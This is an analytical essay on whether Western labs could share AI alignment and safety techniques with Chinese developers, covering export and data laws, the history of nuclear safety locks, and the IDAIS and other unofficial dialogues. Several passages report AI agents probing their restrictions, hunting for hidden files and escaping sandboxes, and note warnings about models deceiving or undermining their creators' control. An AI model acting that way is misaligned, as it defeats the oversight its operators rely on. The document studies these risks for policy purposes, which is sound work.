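The EU has no general equivalent of the US deemed export rule, so a French lab can usually tell a Chinese visitor in Paris something that an American lab would have to treat as an export in California. The EU's dual-use regulation can require permission to give a visitor technical help, but only when the help relates to items on its control list and weapons or military uses are in question.

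Privacy law may be a bigger obstacle to sharing training data. Preference data often come from real conversations, and European users' personal data can go to China only with protection equivalent to Europe's. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because the company had not shown that user data accessible to its staff in China had that protection.

British export controls resemble the EU's, but Britain has two further powers. Researchers from China and many other countries need a government certificate to study or work on certain sensitive subjects at a British university. Ministers can also block technology deals under the National Security and Investment Act. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. A lab could face the same review if it licensed an alignment technique to a Chinese developer,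 but not if it published the technique.

### What China lets out

China also restricts exports. Its commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, they added technology for personalised recommendations and for AI interfaces that understand speech and conversation. An official could perhaps read the second entry to include a method for training a chatbot. A company must get approval before it begins serious negotiations with a foreign buyer over technology that needs a licence.

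Chinese data rules could delay the exchange of incident reports. A Chinese company needs a security review by the Cyberspace Administration before it sends abroad "important data", a loosely defined category, or the personal information of more than a million people. For sensitive information such as medical records, the threshold is 10,000 people. If an AI agent caused an accident at a Chinese hospital, the logs that would help a Western lab understand it might have to wait for that review. A summary without personal details would be much easier to send.

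### One method, from the paper to a conversation

Suppose a lab in San Francisco invents a way to train refusals and posts the paper and code online. The EAR no longer apply to either because both are published. Engineers at DeepSeek, Z.ai and a Chinese military university may download them.

A month later a Chinese engineer visits. She has tried the method and found that her model refuses too many harmless questions. A lab researcher tells her the unpublished settings, including how many ordinary questions to mix with the dangerous ones and when to stop training.

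The lab had kept the settings private as a commercial secret, so they are not fundamental research. Disclosing them to a Chinese citizen without a green card is a release and also a deemed export to China. The settings are not on the control list, so the lab probably doesn't need a licence if that person works for a company that is not on the Entity List.

The answer probably changes if she works for Z.ai, because telling an engineer who is visiting on her employer's behalf is hard to distinguish from telling the employer. It would also change if the researcher knew that the engineer wanted the settings for a Chinese military intelligence service. And if they began discussing how the lab designs its computing hardware, the conversation might cover technology on the list, whoever employs her.

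Holding the meeting in London wouldn't help, since American technology stays under American rules when an American company releases it abroad. A simpler solution is for the lab to publish the settings in an appendix to the paper before she arrives. She can then ask about them freely, but the lab will have revealed its secret to everybody else too.

If she offers her own company's unpublished settings in return, Chinese law applies to her. Her employer would have to decide whether the catalogue covers them, ideally before she travels.

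## What happened when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with rivals?

From the early 1960s, American officials repeatedly had to decide whether to help a rival keep its nuclear weapons from going off by accident or falling into the wrong hands. They helped the Soviet Union and later Russia, but refused to give China and Pakistan the best-known device for this purpose. People who want to share AI safety methods usually cite the Soviet case, but the refusals may be more instructive.

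### Locks and sensors

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The arming circuits don't work until someone enters the code, so neither a thief nor an officer acting without orders can set the weapon off. American engineers developed PALs to secure weapons stationed in Europe. In December 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases with members of Congress and was alarmed to find American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by a single American sentry. He discussed the idea of a lock with engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons in NATO's European forces.

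The first permissive action links (PALs) were electromechanical combination locks that technicians could add to existing weapons. Engineers later built the lock deep into the warhead, and some versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

An environmental sensing device is a switch that protects against accidents by closing only when it detects conditions the weapon would meet in a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. If a warhead falls off a lorry, the switch stays open because the warhead hasn't gone through a launch.

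An American president has a selfish reason to want both devices in enemy weapons. A missile fired by a rogue Soviet colonel would destroy an American city as thoroughly as one fired on orders from Moscow, and Washington might retaliate before anyone knew what had happened. A PAL makes such a launch much harder without making the weapon's explosion any larger.

### Ding's explanation

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some rivals and not others. He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in 1961–63, China in 1990–99, Pakistan in 1998–2003 and Russia in 1994–2007, using the historical record and participants' accounts.

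Fear of an accident can't explain the pattern by itself, because American officials also feared for the safety of Pakistan's weapons. Ding argues that sharing depends on how complex the technology is. Rivals can share a simple device by sharing only the idea. Once Soviet engineers heard that a lock between the operator and the arming circuits was possible and useful, they could build their own.

A complex device is part of the weapon's design, and fitting it takes tacit knowledge. This creates a problem for each side:

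- The country giving help has to explain how it solved the problem in its own warheads, which may reveal how those warheads work.
- The country receiving help has to describe its weapons to a rival. If it accepts finished hardware instead, it can't be sure that the hardware has no hidden flaw, such as a switch that would let the Americans disable its weapons in a war.

Scientists who have worked together for years can reduce both problems. They learn which questions are safe to ask and can judge whether a colleague's explanation makes sense. Ding therefore expects rivals to share simple safety technology whenever they have a good reason to, but to share complex technology only where their technical experts already cooperate closely.

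| Case | What the United States offered | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The principle of the coded lock | Working devices and detailed designs |
| China, 1990–99 | Methods of guarding and keeping track of nuclear material | PALs and other warhead safety technology |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Equipment and training for guarding nuclear sites | PALs |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Joint work on the safety and security of warheads | Warhead designs |

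American officials could do much of their sharing with the Soviet Union in public. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a speech in Michigan, expecting the Soviets to take notice. Soviet weapons later had locks too, though outsiders can't tell how much the American disclosure contributed.

By the time Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American PALs had become far more complex. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Washington helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites, but American officials had several reasons to withhold the locks. Pakistan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars the recognised nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons. The officials also feared that the locks could lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Experts believed that Pakistan stored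 its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft, a crude but effective safeguard, and that a reliable lock might persuade its generals to keep complete weapons ready for use.

Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons, so Pakistan might have refused PALs even if Washington had offered them. The officials later said that they had developed coded controls themselves.

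The collapse of the Soviet Union left Russia's huge arsenal in the care of laboratories that could hardly pay their staff. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other in 1992, and under an agreement signed in 1994 they worked on the safety of warheads and the storage and monitoring of dangerous material. They agreed on security rules beforehand and discussed procedures and general techniques rather than specific designs. This case best supports Ding's claim that close cooperation can make it possible to share complex technology.

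### How the exchanges with China began

Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, took part in many of the Chinese exchanges. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) traces them to 1978, when a Chinese delegation interested mainly in basic physics visited Los Alamos. One member was Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University, who spent the next 16 years bringing American and Chinese weapons scientists together.

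At a Washington banquet in January 1979, the Chinese physicist K. C. Wang asked Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, what his interests were. Agnew replied "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. In 1982 Yang arranged for Agnew, by then a private citizen, to become the first Westerner to see the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. Agnew pocketed rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse and took home a Chinese request for help with PALs.

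The Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument also seems weaker than it was for Pakistan, because the treaty counts any country that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as a nuclear power, and China had tested one in 1964.

Visits continued without the locks, and in 1990 five Americans saw Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Two were weapons scientists and the other three analysed foreign intelligence. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew this and still gave them extraordinary access. In 1994 a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada test site in return, and the Department of Energy refused.

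Hecker made his first visits that year. His team concluded that the Chinese relied on strict procedures to prevent accidents because they had not designed safety into the weapons. Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, so if a warhead's conventional explosive went off by accident at a single point, it could cause a significant nuclear explosion. In a memo to the Department of Energy, the team wrote that Russia might by then have helped China with PALs.

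His Chinese hosts expressed particular interest in working on weapons safety, and he recommended it as one of four subjects. The State Department approved a programme in July 1994, but officials from six agencies supervised it and limited it to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and guarding nuclear material. Most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The Department of Energy also brought in more of its laboratories, and Los Alamos lost its close contact with China's weapons scientists.

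Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The programme's most important achievement, and one of its last, was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where the United States and China showed Chinese officials and industry a complete system for protecting nuclear material.

### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to find out whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead carried by American submarine missiles.

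In a classified report finished in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons. On 6 March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors charged him with moving restricted data to an insecure computer, not with spying, and persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge released him with an apology. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short. Hecker, however, calls Lee's security violations egregious.

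An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage in April 1999. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, including basic design details of the W-88 warhead, and that this had probably sped up its later weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised against abandoning scientific contacts. A group of Stanford scholars said the Cox report got some important facts wrong and reached unwarranted conclusions.

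Nobody has shown that the secrets leaked through the exchanges. The joint projects can't have been the source, because the informant came forward two years before they began. Earlier visits are harder to rule out, although Hecker says that in nearly thirty years nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He has a personal stake, since he ran the laboratory for much of the period.

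American agencies and members of Congress then strongly discouraged contact, and Beijing ended it. The weapons laboratories came close to resuming cooperation in the following years. General Qian Shaojun, who ran Chinese weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who oversaw the American laboratories, could get officials in the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian insisted on both words, partly because the accusations had also hurt his own side. Many Chinese people had believed them, and some veterans of the weapons programme found that even friends and relatives thought they had relied on stolen work.

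### What the two countries gained and lost

Civilian work recovered better. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material near the venues. A joint training centre for nuclear security opened near Beijing in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that continued technical work with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020, including on nuclear terrorism. But according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security.

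When Washington held back, China's weapons laboratories kept working with Russia's, which cared less about safety. Hecker searched Russian publications and found a robust collaboration that began in the early 1990s and focused on science relevant to nuclear weapons. He found little in the publications about the safety and security subjects that interested the Americans most.

Sceptics can also draw on Hecker's history. He thinks the conventional American story of large-scale theft underestimates Chinese scientists, who he says were after the "how" rather than the "what". They mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories chose problems, trained people and tied experiments to computer models. He means this as a defence of the exchanges, but knowing how to run a weapons laboratory may be worth more than a stolen drawing. China's weapons complex now rivals America's in most of the technologies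 used to maintain warheads without testing. However, Chinese students and returning scientists probably carried home far more of this knowledge than official delegations did.

The two sides also wanted different things. Hu Side, a former head of China's main weapons laboratory, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear material and related subjects. He was more interested in basic science, and said cooperation would improve China's science at lower cost. A Western AI lab might likewise offer a Chinese company tests for dangerous abilities and find that the company's engineers would rather discuss reinforcement learning.

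### RAND and Ding on the Soviet case

RAND sees the Soviet case as evidence that countries should build relationships early. It argues that earlier contact between experts was an important reason why sharing PALs with the Soviet Union succeeded, and that a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, where circumstances otherwise favoured it. It recommends talking to Chinese AI experts now so that the United States and China can cooperate on harder problems later.

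Ding thinks the early PALs were simple enough to share with little technical cooperation. He and RAND agree about complex technology and the value of relationships, but they draw different lessons from 1962. RAND's view implies that a country will struggle to share even a lock if it has not built a relationship, while Ding's implies that it can share a simple idea straight away and needs the relationship only for complex technology.

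Ding's reading seems to fit the Soviet case better, because an official can't give much technical help in a public speech. RAND could answer that American and Soviet scientists had been meeting at unofficial conferences since 1957, which may have made Moscow more willing to believe what it heard.

The Chinese case is difficult for both. By 1994 American and Chinese scientists had been visiting each other for 16 years, and the Chinese were asking for help with weapons safety, but officials in Washington excluded the subject from the programme. Contact between experts may be necessary for sharing complex technology, but it didn't protect this programme from a suspicious Congress or officials who had never met the scientists. The Russian programme had stronger political support because the danger of stolen Soviet weapons was obvious to almost everyone.

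### A PAL for AI

Some Americans have suggested that AI needs its own PAL. Ding cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president and published its final report in 2021, and Jason Matheny, a member of the commission who later became president of RAND. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports that the commission also opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russian and Chinese commitments to be "empty ones". These positions are compatible because a lock can protect Americans even if the country that installs it breaks its promises.

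The AI safeguards closest to a PAL are outside the model, and an engineer can describe them in a sentence. For example, a developer can require a person's approval before an agent sends money or deletes files. A company can also limit a model's strongest hacking abilities to customers whose identity it has checked. This is the nearest equivalent, because a PAL also separates authorised users from everyone else. Something like an environmental sensing device is possible too, since the software that runs an agent could block connections to any computer that is not on an approved list, whatever the agent decides.

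Western labs could share these ideas as McNaughton shared the lock, in a speech or a short paper, and Chinese engineers could build their own versions without having to trust American code. Many of them surely know the ideas already. But describing a safeguard is much easier than making it work. OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet, but they reached it through a service for installing software. A list of such mistakes might be more useful to a Chinese developer than the principle behind the safeguard.

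Preference fine-tuning is more like one-point safety. Neither can be added as a separate part, because one-point safety has to be built into the warhead's design and fine-tuning changes parameters throughout the network. The right settings also depend on the model. Constitutional AI worked for Anthropic but made a much smaller model less helpful when Zhang copied the method from the published paper. To make the method work better for DeepSeek, Anthropic's engineers might have to examine DeepSeek's data and training runs, and explain in return how they had handled the same problem with Claude. Both companies would then face the difficulty that Ding describes for complex nuclear technology.

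Training a model to resist jailbreaks and using interpretability tools to monitor it are also closely tied to a particular model. Content filters fall in between. A filter is a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers, so another company can attach it to its own model. But DeepSeek might suspect that an American filter would let certain phrases through, just as Pakistani officials suspected American locks. The company could train its own filter from a description of the method, though it would need suitable examples.

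The most familiar objection to the analogy, that a PAL leaves a bomb's yield unchanged while RLHF can make a model much more useful to its customers, applies only to the simplest nuclear safety technology. Chinese weapons scientists told Hecker's team in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve the safety of their weapons. During that visit, China carried out a test without telling the team. The test demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads that would later allow several to fit on one missile. The Chinese tests of the 1990s produced warheads that were smaller and lighter as well as safer. American help with one-point safety could therefore have raised much the same worry as help with RLHF does now.

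Another difference is that the Soviet leaders owned every Soviet weapon, whereas a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights loses control of the copies people download. The Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear a disobedient commander, so they wanted locks on those weapons as much as the Americans did. A Chinese company can require approval for risky actions on its own service, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave that requirement out.

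A bomb also doesn't try to get around its lock, so a PAL only has to stop people, who rarely get the chance to try. An AI agent may test its restrictions thousands of times while it works on an ordinary task, as OpenAI's agents did when they searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. A PAL for AI would have to withstand the system it was attached to, a problem American and Soviet engineers didn't face in the 1960s. That would become harder as the system improved.

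## What have unofficial talks between Chinese and Western experts proposed?

Chinese and Western scientists have been discussing AI that gets around its restrictions since 2023, mostly in unofficial meetings. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the non-profit Safe AI Forum organises. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, founded the series. The group has met five times, most recently in April 2026, and has issued a joint statement each time. The signatories have made many requests, but have seldom asked labs to share alignment techniques.

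### The five IDAIS statements

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. Its 19 signatories included the four founders, Max Tegmark of MIT and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre CHAI, gives their joint statement. The scientists called AI safety a global public good and wanted "advances in safety shared widely". This is the broadest request for sharing in the series, but it is only half a sentence long. The signatories did not explain which advances they meant or who should share them with whom. Most of their other requests concerned regulation within each country. They wanted governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They also wanted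 leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, was mainly about red lines, meaning things that no AI system should ever do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joined the founders. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed that no AI system should:

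- copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance"
- act to increase its own power unduly
- give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

They wanted countries to enforce these limits by letting a developer into global markets only if its home country's rules met a common standard. They also asked for visiting researcher programmes and in-depth safety workshops. Researchers share tacit knowledge in these settings, so this modest request might move more know-how between countries than the broader one made at Oxford.

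The Venice meeting in September 2024 went furthest on verification, meaning ways for outsiders to check that a safety claim is true. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that governments and philanthropists fund research that would let a state check a developer's test results, and perhaps one day another state's claims. The methods could include independent audits, software records, and mechanisms built into AI chips. If such methods worked, China could show that a company had tested its model, and the United States could believe it without trusting Beijing or seeing the model's weights.

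The Venice signatories also urged states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from the race for more capable AI. They did not explain what to do about methods such as RLHF that are used in both areas.

The next meeting was in Shanghai in July 2025, with the Shanghai AI Lab as a partner. According to IDAIS, the scientists warned that some AI systems already show a "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out that earlier statements had treated this mostly as a future danger. The scientists asked developers to test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and asked states to agree on verifiable red lines. They also called for research on AI that is safe by design. None of these requests involves labs teaching each other alignment techniques.

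The London meeting at the Royal Society in April 2026 turned to people who misuse AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that people with few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They made the most specific requests for sharing so far:

- Governments should help companies share best practices for safeguards against biological misuse. The safeguards they list include refusal training and programs that monitor use.
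- Developers and researchers should publish open-source tools for pretraining data filtering, which removes dangerous biological knowledge from the text a model learns from.
- Governments and industry should share signs of AI-enabled hacking, including across borders.

The signatories asked for cross-border arrangements only in the last case. They did not say whether American and Chinese companies should share best practices with each other. They wanted leading AI countries to develop their own capacity to test for dangerous abilities, which is closer to Sheehan's "safety in parallel" than to joint research.

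### What the scientists exchanged

The organisers describe the discussions only in general terms. Researchers in Beijing shared their research agendas, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). An agenda covers what a group intends to study and perhaps why, but not how to train a model. The Venice sessions covered verification and early-warning thresholds (levels of ability at which a developer should take extra care). In Shanghai the scientists discussed evidence that models deceive people. A Safe AI Forum delegation also held a seminar with Yao and others at Tsinghua in March 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

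None of these accounts mentions anyone sharing code, training data or unpublished settings. The participants may have learned useful things over the three days, but the public record contains nothing an engineer could use to make a model safer.

### Did anyone act on the statements?

After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to executives including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. The organisers report that the officials were enthusiastic. On his 2025 trip to Shanghai, Hinton met the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top bodies. Concordia AI notes that the official accounts don't specify which risks the two discussed.

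In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' announcement of the Venice statement, Zhang Ya-Qin says that many governments, including China's, have used the dialogues as a source for their policies. He helped found the series, and he names no policy, which makes his claim hard to check.

Some Chinese policies resemble the statements. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) the day after the Shanghai meeting ended. According to Concordia AI, the plan calls for shared testing platforms and international exchanges of best practice on safety. Officials must have drafted it before the meeting, so only previous meetings could have influenced it. In a 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, Xi Jinping spoke publicly about losing control of AI, apparently for the first time. A contributor to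 the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, thinks it is still unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way safety researchers do.

There is stronger evidence that the dialogues influenced the Shanghai AI Lab. Two of its researchers signed the Venice statement, and the risk framework the lab wrote with Concordia AI in 2025 sets red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons, which closely matches the Beijing and Venice statements. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Concordia AI had cited the Beijing dialogue as a model for international red lines. However, Western companies' frameworks also use thresholds, so the Chinese framework might have looked much the same without the dialogues.

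The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, appeared in February 2025, five months after the Venice signatories had urged states to support such bodies. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits prominent Chinese experts with its creation. Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, have signed several IDAIS statements, and both spoke at the association's first big public session on safety. Regular meetings with foreign colleagues probably helped people like them argue for a Chinese institute, but Beijing also had a reason to want one because Britain and the United States already had theirs.

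The effects on companies are harder to find. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. Two months later, his company made the Seoul promise of a safety framework, but it had not kept that promise by July 2026. No leading developer is known to have adopted the one-third spending target.

The London signatories wanted developers to test models with advanced hacking skills before release and to delay wide release if necessary. They thought this especially important for open-weight models. Three months later, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights soon after announcing the model. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 fits the advice better, but there is no public evidence that it resulted from the London meeting.

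### The Geneva meetings of 2023

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Neither side publicised the meetings, which the Financial Times revealed in January 2024. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mostly on Middle Eastern conflicts, brought the two sides together. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part.

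The participants published no agreed text, so outsiders can't compare what they promised with what they later did. The newspaper reported that they discussed areas for technical cooperation and encouraged investment in safety research. They also planned to discuss how to align AI with each society's laws and values. That subject is close to alignment methods, but there is no public record that anyone explained a training technique. People involved believed the talks had fed into discussions at the UN Security Council and at Britain's summit, where China signed a declaration on AI risks, though both events had many other sources of advice.

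Western lab staff attended these meetings, but no Chinese developers did. A visiting OpenAI researcher could therefore have explained a method there without reaching anyone who trained a commercial Chinese model.

### Brookings, Tsinghua and the National Committee

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which began in 2019, deals mainly with AI in national security. Two of its leading figures, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, published a pair of essays in 2020 on limiting military uses of AI. Its clearest written product is the glossary the two sides worked on after their Munich meeting. Shared definitions don't make any model safer, but they can prevent misunderstanding, for example when a diplomat proposes to ban "loss of control" and the other side understands the term differently.

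These talks may have influenced one government decision. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By then, participants in unofficial talks had spent years discussing human control over military AI, and some had close contacts in government. But neither government has publicly credited the talks, and American officials had their own reasons to want the agreement. Even if the talks contributed, they helped the two countries agree on a rule rather than a technique.

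The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, runs several unofficial dialogues, including one on the digital economy that has published a consensus document naming its delegates. The document shows what the participants accepted, but it commits no government or company. The dialogue covers a wider subject than AI safety, and there is no public sign that it has involved an exchange of alignment methods or led a lab to change its practice.

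### Contact between labs in 2026

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests they had run on each other's models. Each company had turned off some safeguards for the other's testers, so that they could look for bad behaviour the safeguards might hide. No American lab is known to have done anything similar with a Chinese lab.

The nearest equivalent in 2026 seems to be the expert exchange behind the Singapore Consensus, held on 18 and 19 May. Chinese and Western scientists sat on its steering committee with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The exchange's research priorities, which Singapore AISI published in July, cover tests for loss of control and secure systems for running evaluations. They are more technical than a list of red lines, and people from Huawei and Ant Group contributed. But contributors can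 agree that a problem deserves research without revealing how their own companies handle it. Any effects on company practice would also be hard to see so soon.

### Professors who can't stop a release

The most common criticism of these dialogues is that the Chinese participants are mostly academics, who don't decide what DeepSeek or Alibaba releases. The lists of signatories to the first four IDAIS statements support this criticism. The table counts signatories whom the organisers list as working for a company that trains large models.

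| Meeting | Signatories | From companies that train large models |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | None |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance) |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | Tang Jie (Zhipu), Sam Bowman (Anthropic) |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | Zhu Yibo (Stepfun), Sam Bowman (Anthropic) |

Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed. Staff from Western labs were no better represented than staff from Chinese labs. The Venice statement is the only one signed by people from both Anthropic and Zhipu. Four months later, Zhipu's listing on the US Entity List began to limit what Anthropic could tell the company.

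Supporters can reply that professors have more influence in China than this table suggests. Concordia AI cites Zheng Nanning, a former university president who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, he publicly warned that AI might escape human control once it controlled its own training. If Beijing decides to require tests for dangerous abilities, a professor who advises officials could matter more than an engineer at DeepSeek. This reply is strong for red lines and regulation but weak for alignment techniques, which only help if they reach the people who train the models.

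### Cheap words

Critics also object that signatories give up nothing by signing a statement. The Beijing red lines leave much room for argument, since a company could always claim its agent had not increased its power "unduly". Futurism complained that the Venice statement was vague about the exact risks. Fortune (2023) noted that the academics who signed the Oxford statement went beyond the official Chinese position.

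That last point also counts slightly in the signatories' favour, because it can be awkward for a Chinese academic to ask for more regulation than the government wants. The London signatories also supported delaying powerful open-weight models, which would hurt Chinese companies in particular. But the signatories themselves wouldn't be hurt, and nobody faces a penalty if a company ignores them.

Verification is the better answer. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that trust should rest on mechanisms that make deception harder and less worthwhile. She wants scientists from China, the United States and other countries to work out what evidence a developer should provide before release and how outsiders could check it without seeing the model's weights or trade secrets. This is the same idea as the Venice funds, and it would turn some easily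 made statements into claims that could be proved false. Most of the methods still need to be invented.

### Who gains respectability?

The last criticism is that dialogues lend legitimacy. Beijing can present a meeting of famous scientists as evidence that it takes safety seriously, even if Chinese companies do little. A Chinese developer might send one executive to sign a statement, then cite it whenever a regulator asks about testing. Hinton's visit coincided with the 2025 World AI Conference, where Premier Li Qiang proposed a new global AI organisation, so his Chinese hosts had diplomatic reasons to welcome him. Intelligence services may also be interested in such meetings.

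Western labs can gain respectability in the same way, and the audits and registration demanded in the statements would apply to everyone. The scientists have met in Britain and Italy as well as China. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) call such meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks in *International AI safety dialogues*, which also advises organisers on how to run them well. Their judgement deserves some caution because Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum. The harm to public understanding is probably small as long as governments and customers judge a company by its test results rather than its signatures.

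### Practical steps suggested in autumn 2026

After the two governments agreed to an official AI dialogue in September 2026, experts in these circles suggested what it should do. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's international security centre wanted each side to name the departments responsible and agree which incidents it must report, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). He also wanted officials and technical experts to meet regularly. His colleague Zhou Bo, a retired army officer, suggested a crisis channel with clear conditions for using it, and neither man asked for Western training methods.

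American experts made compatible suggestions at Brookings on 6 October. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan proposes "selective sharing". The two sides would begin by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, including cases that are already public, and share more as they gained experience. This would be easier than negotiating a full list of what each country must disclose.

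Matt Sheehan also wanted technical exchanges, and did not think they had to wait for binding limits on either side. He suggested discussing how to test for loss of control, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes that an AI agent cannot escape. OpenAI's agents had escaped from their sandboxes that summer, so American engineers had recent mistakes to describe. Of all the unofficial proposals, his comes closest to covering the know-how that Chinese developers seem to lack.

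James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was more cautious. He thought arms control was the wrong model for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. He preferred to start with standards and guidelines. Chan thought official talks were important even if they achieved little at first, because they would show Chinese participants that their leaders approved. Without that approval, Chinese engineers have little reason to risk telling foreigners how a safety test went wrong.

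## Where do Western AI leaders and governments stand?

In 2026, Chan's call for approval from above was partly met. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings, and the heads of leading American AI companies called for agreements that would include China. Nearly every Western leader who has spoken on the subject supports talking to Beijing. Fewer support exchanging test methods, and hardly any have said that Western labs should give Chinese developers alignment techniques.

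### Hinton's argument for sharing techniques

Geoffrey Hinton has gone furthest in supporting this kind of sharing. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he argued that countries will not share ways of making AI smarter, because they compete over weapons and trade. But he said that no government wants AI to take power away from people, so a country that learned how to prevent this would want the others to know. He thought that methods for keeping an AI benevolent might be largely separate from methods for making it intelligent. If so, a country could share its work on benevolence and keep the rest secret. He compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union cooperating to avoid nuclear war during the Cold War.

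Hinton puts the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Anyone who accepts that estimate has reason to care more about the shared danger than about which country is ahead.

The weak point in Hinton's argument is its separation of alignment techniques from techniques that make AI more capable. That separation holds fairly well for some methods, such as removing dangerous knowledge, but badly for RLHF, which made GPT-3 much more useful. Hinton was mostly thinking of a method not yet discovered that would stop an AI much smarter than its makers from wanting to take over. His argument therefore supports promising to share a future discovery more strongly than it supports sending DeepSeek a training recipe now. Even the future method might not stay separate, since companies would trust a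 very intelligent model with more work if they knew it was loyal.

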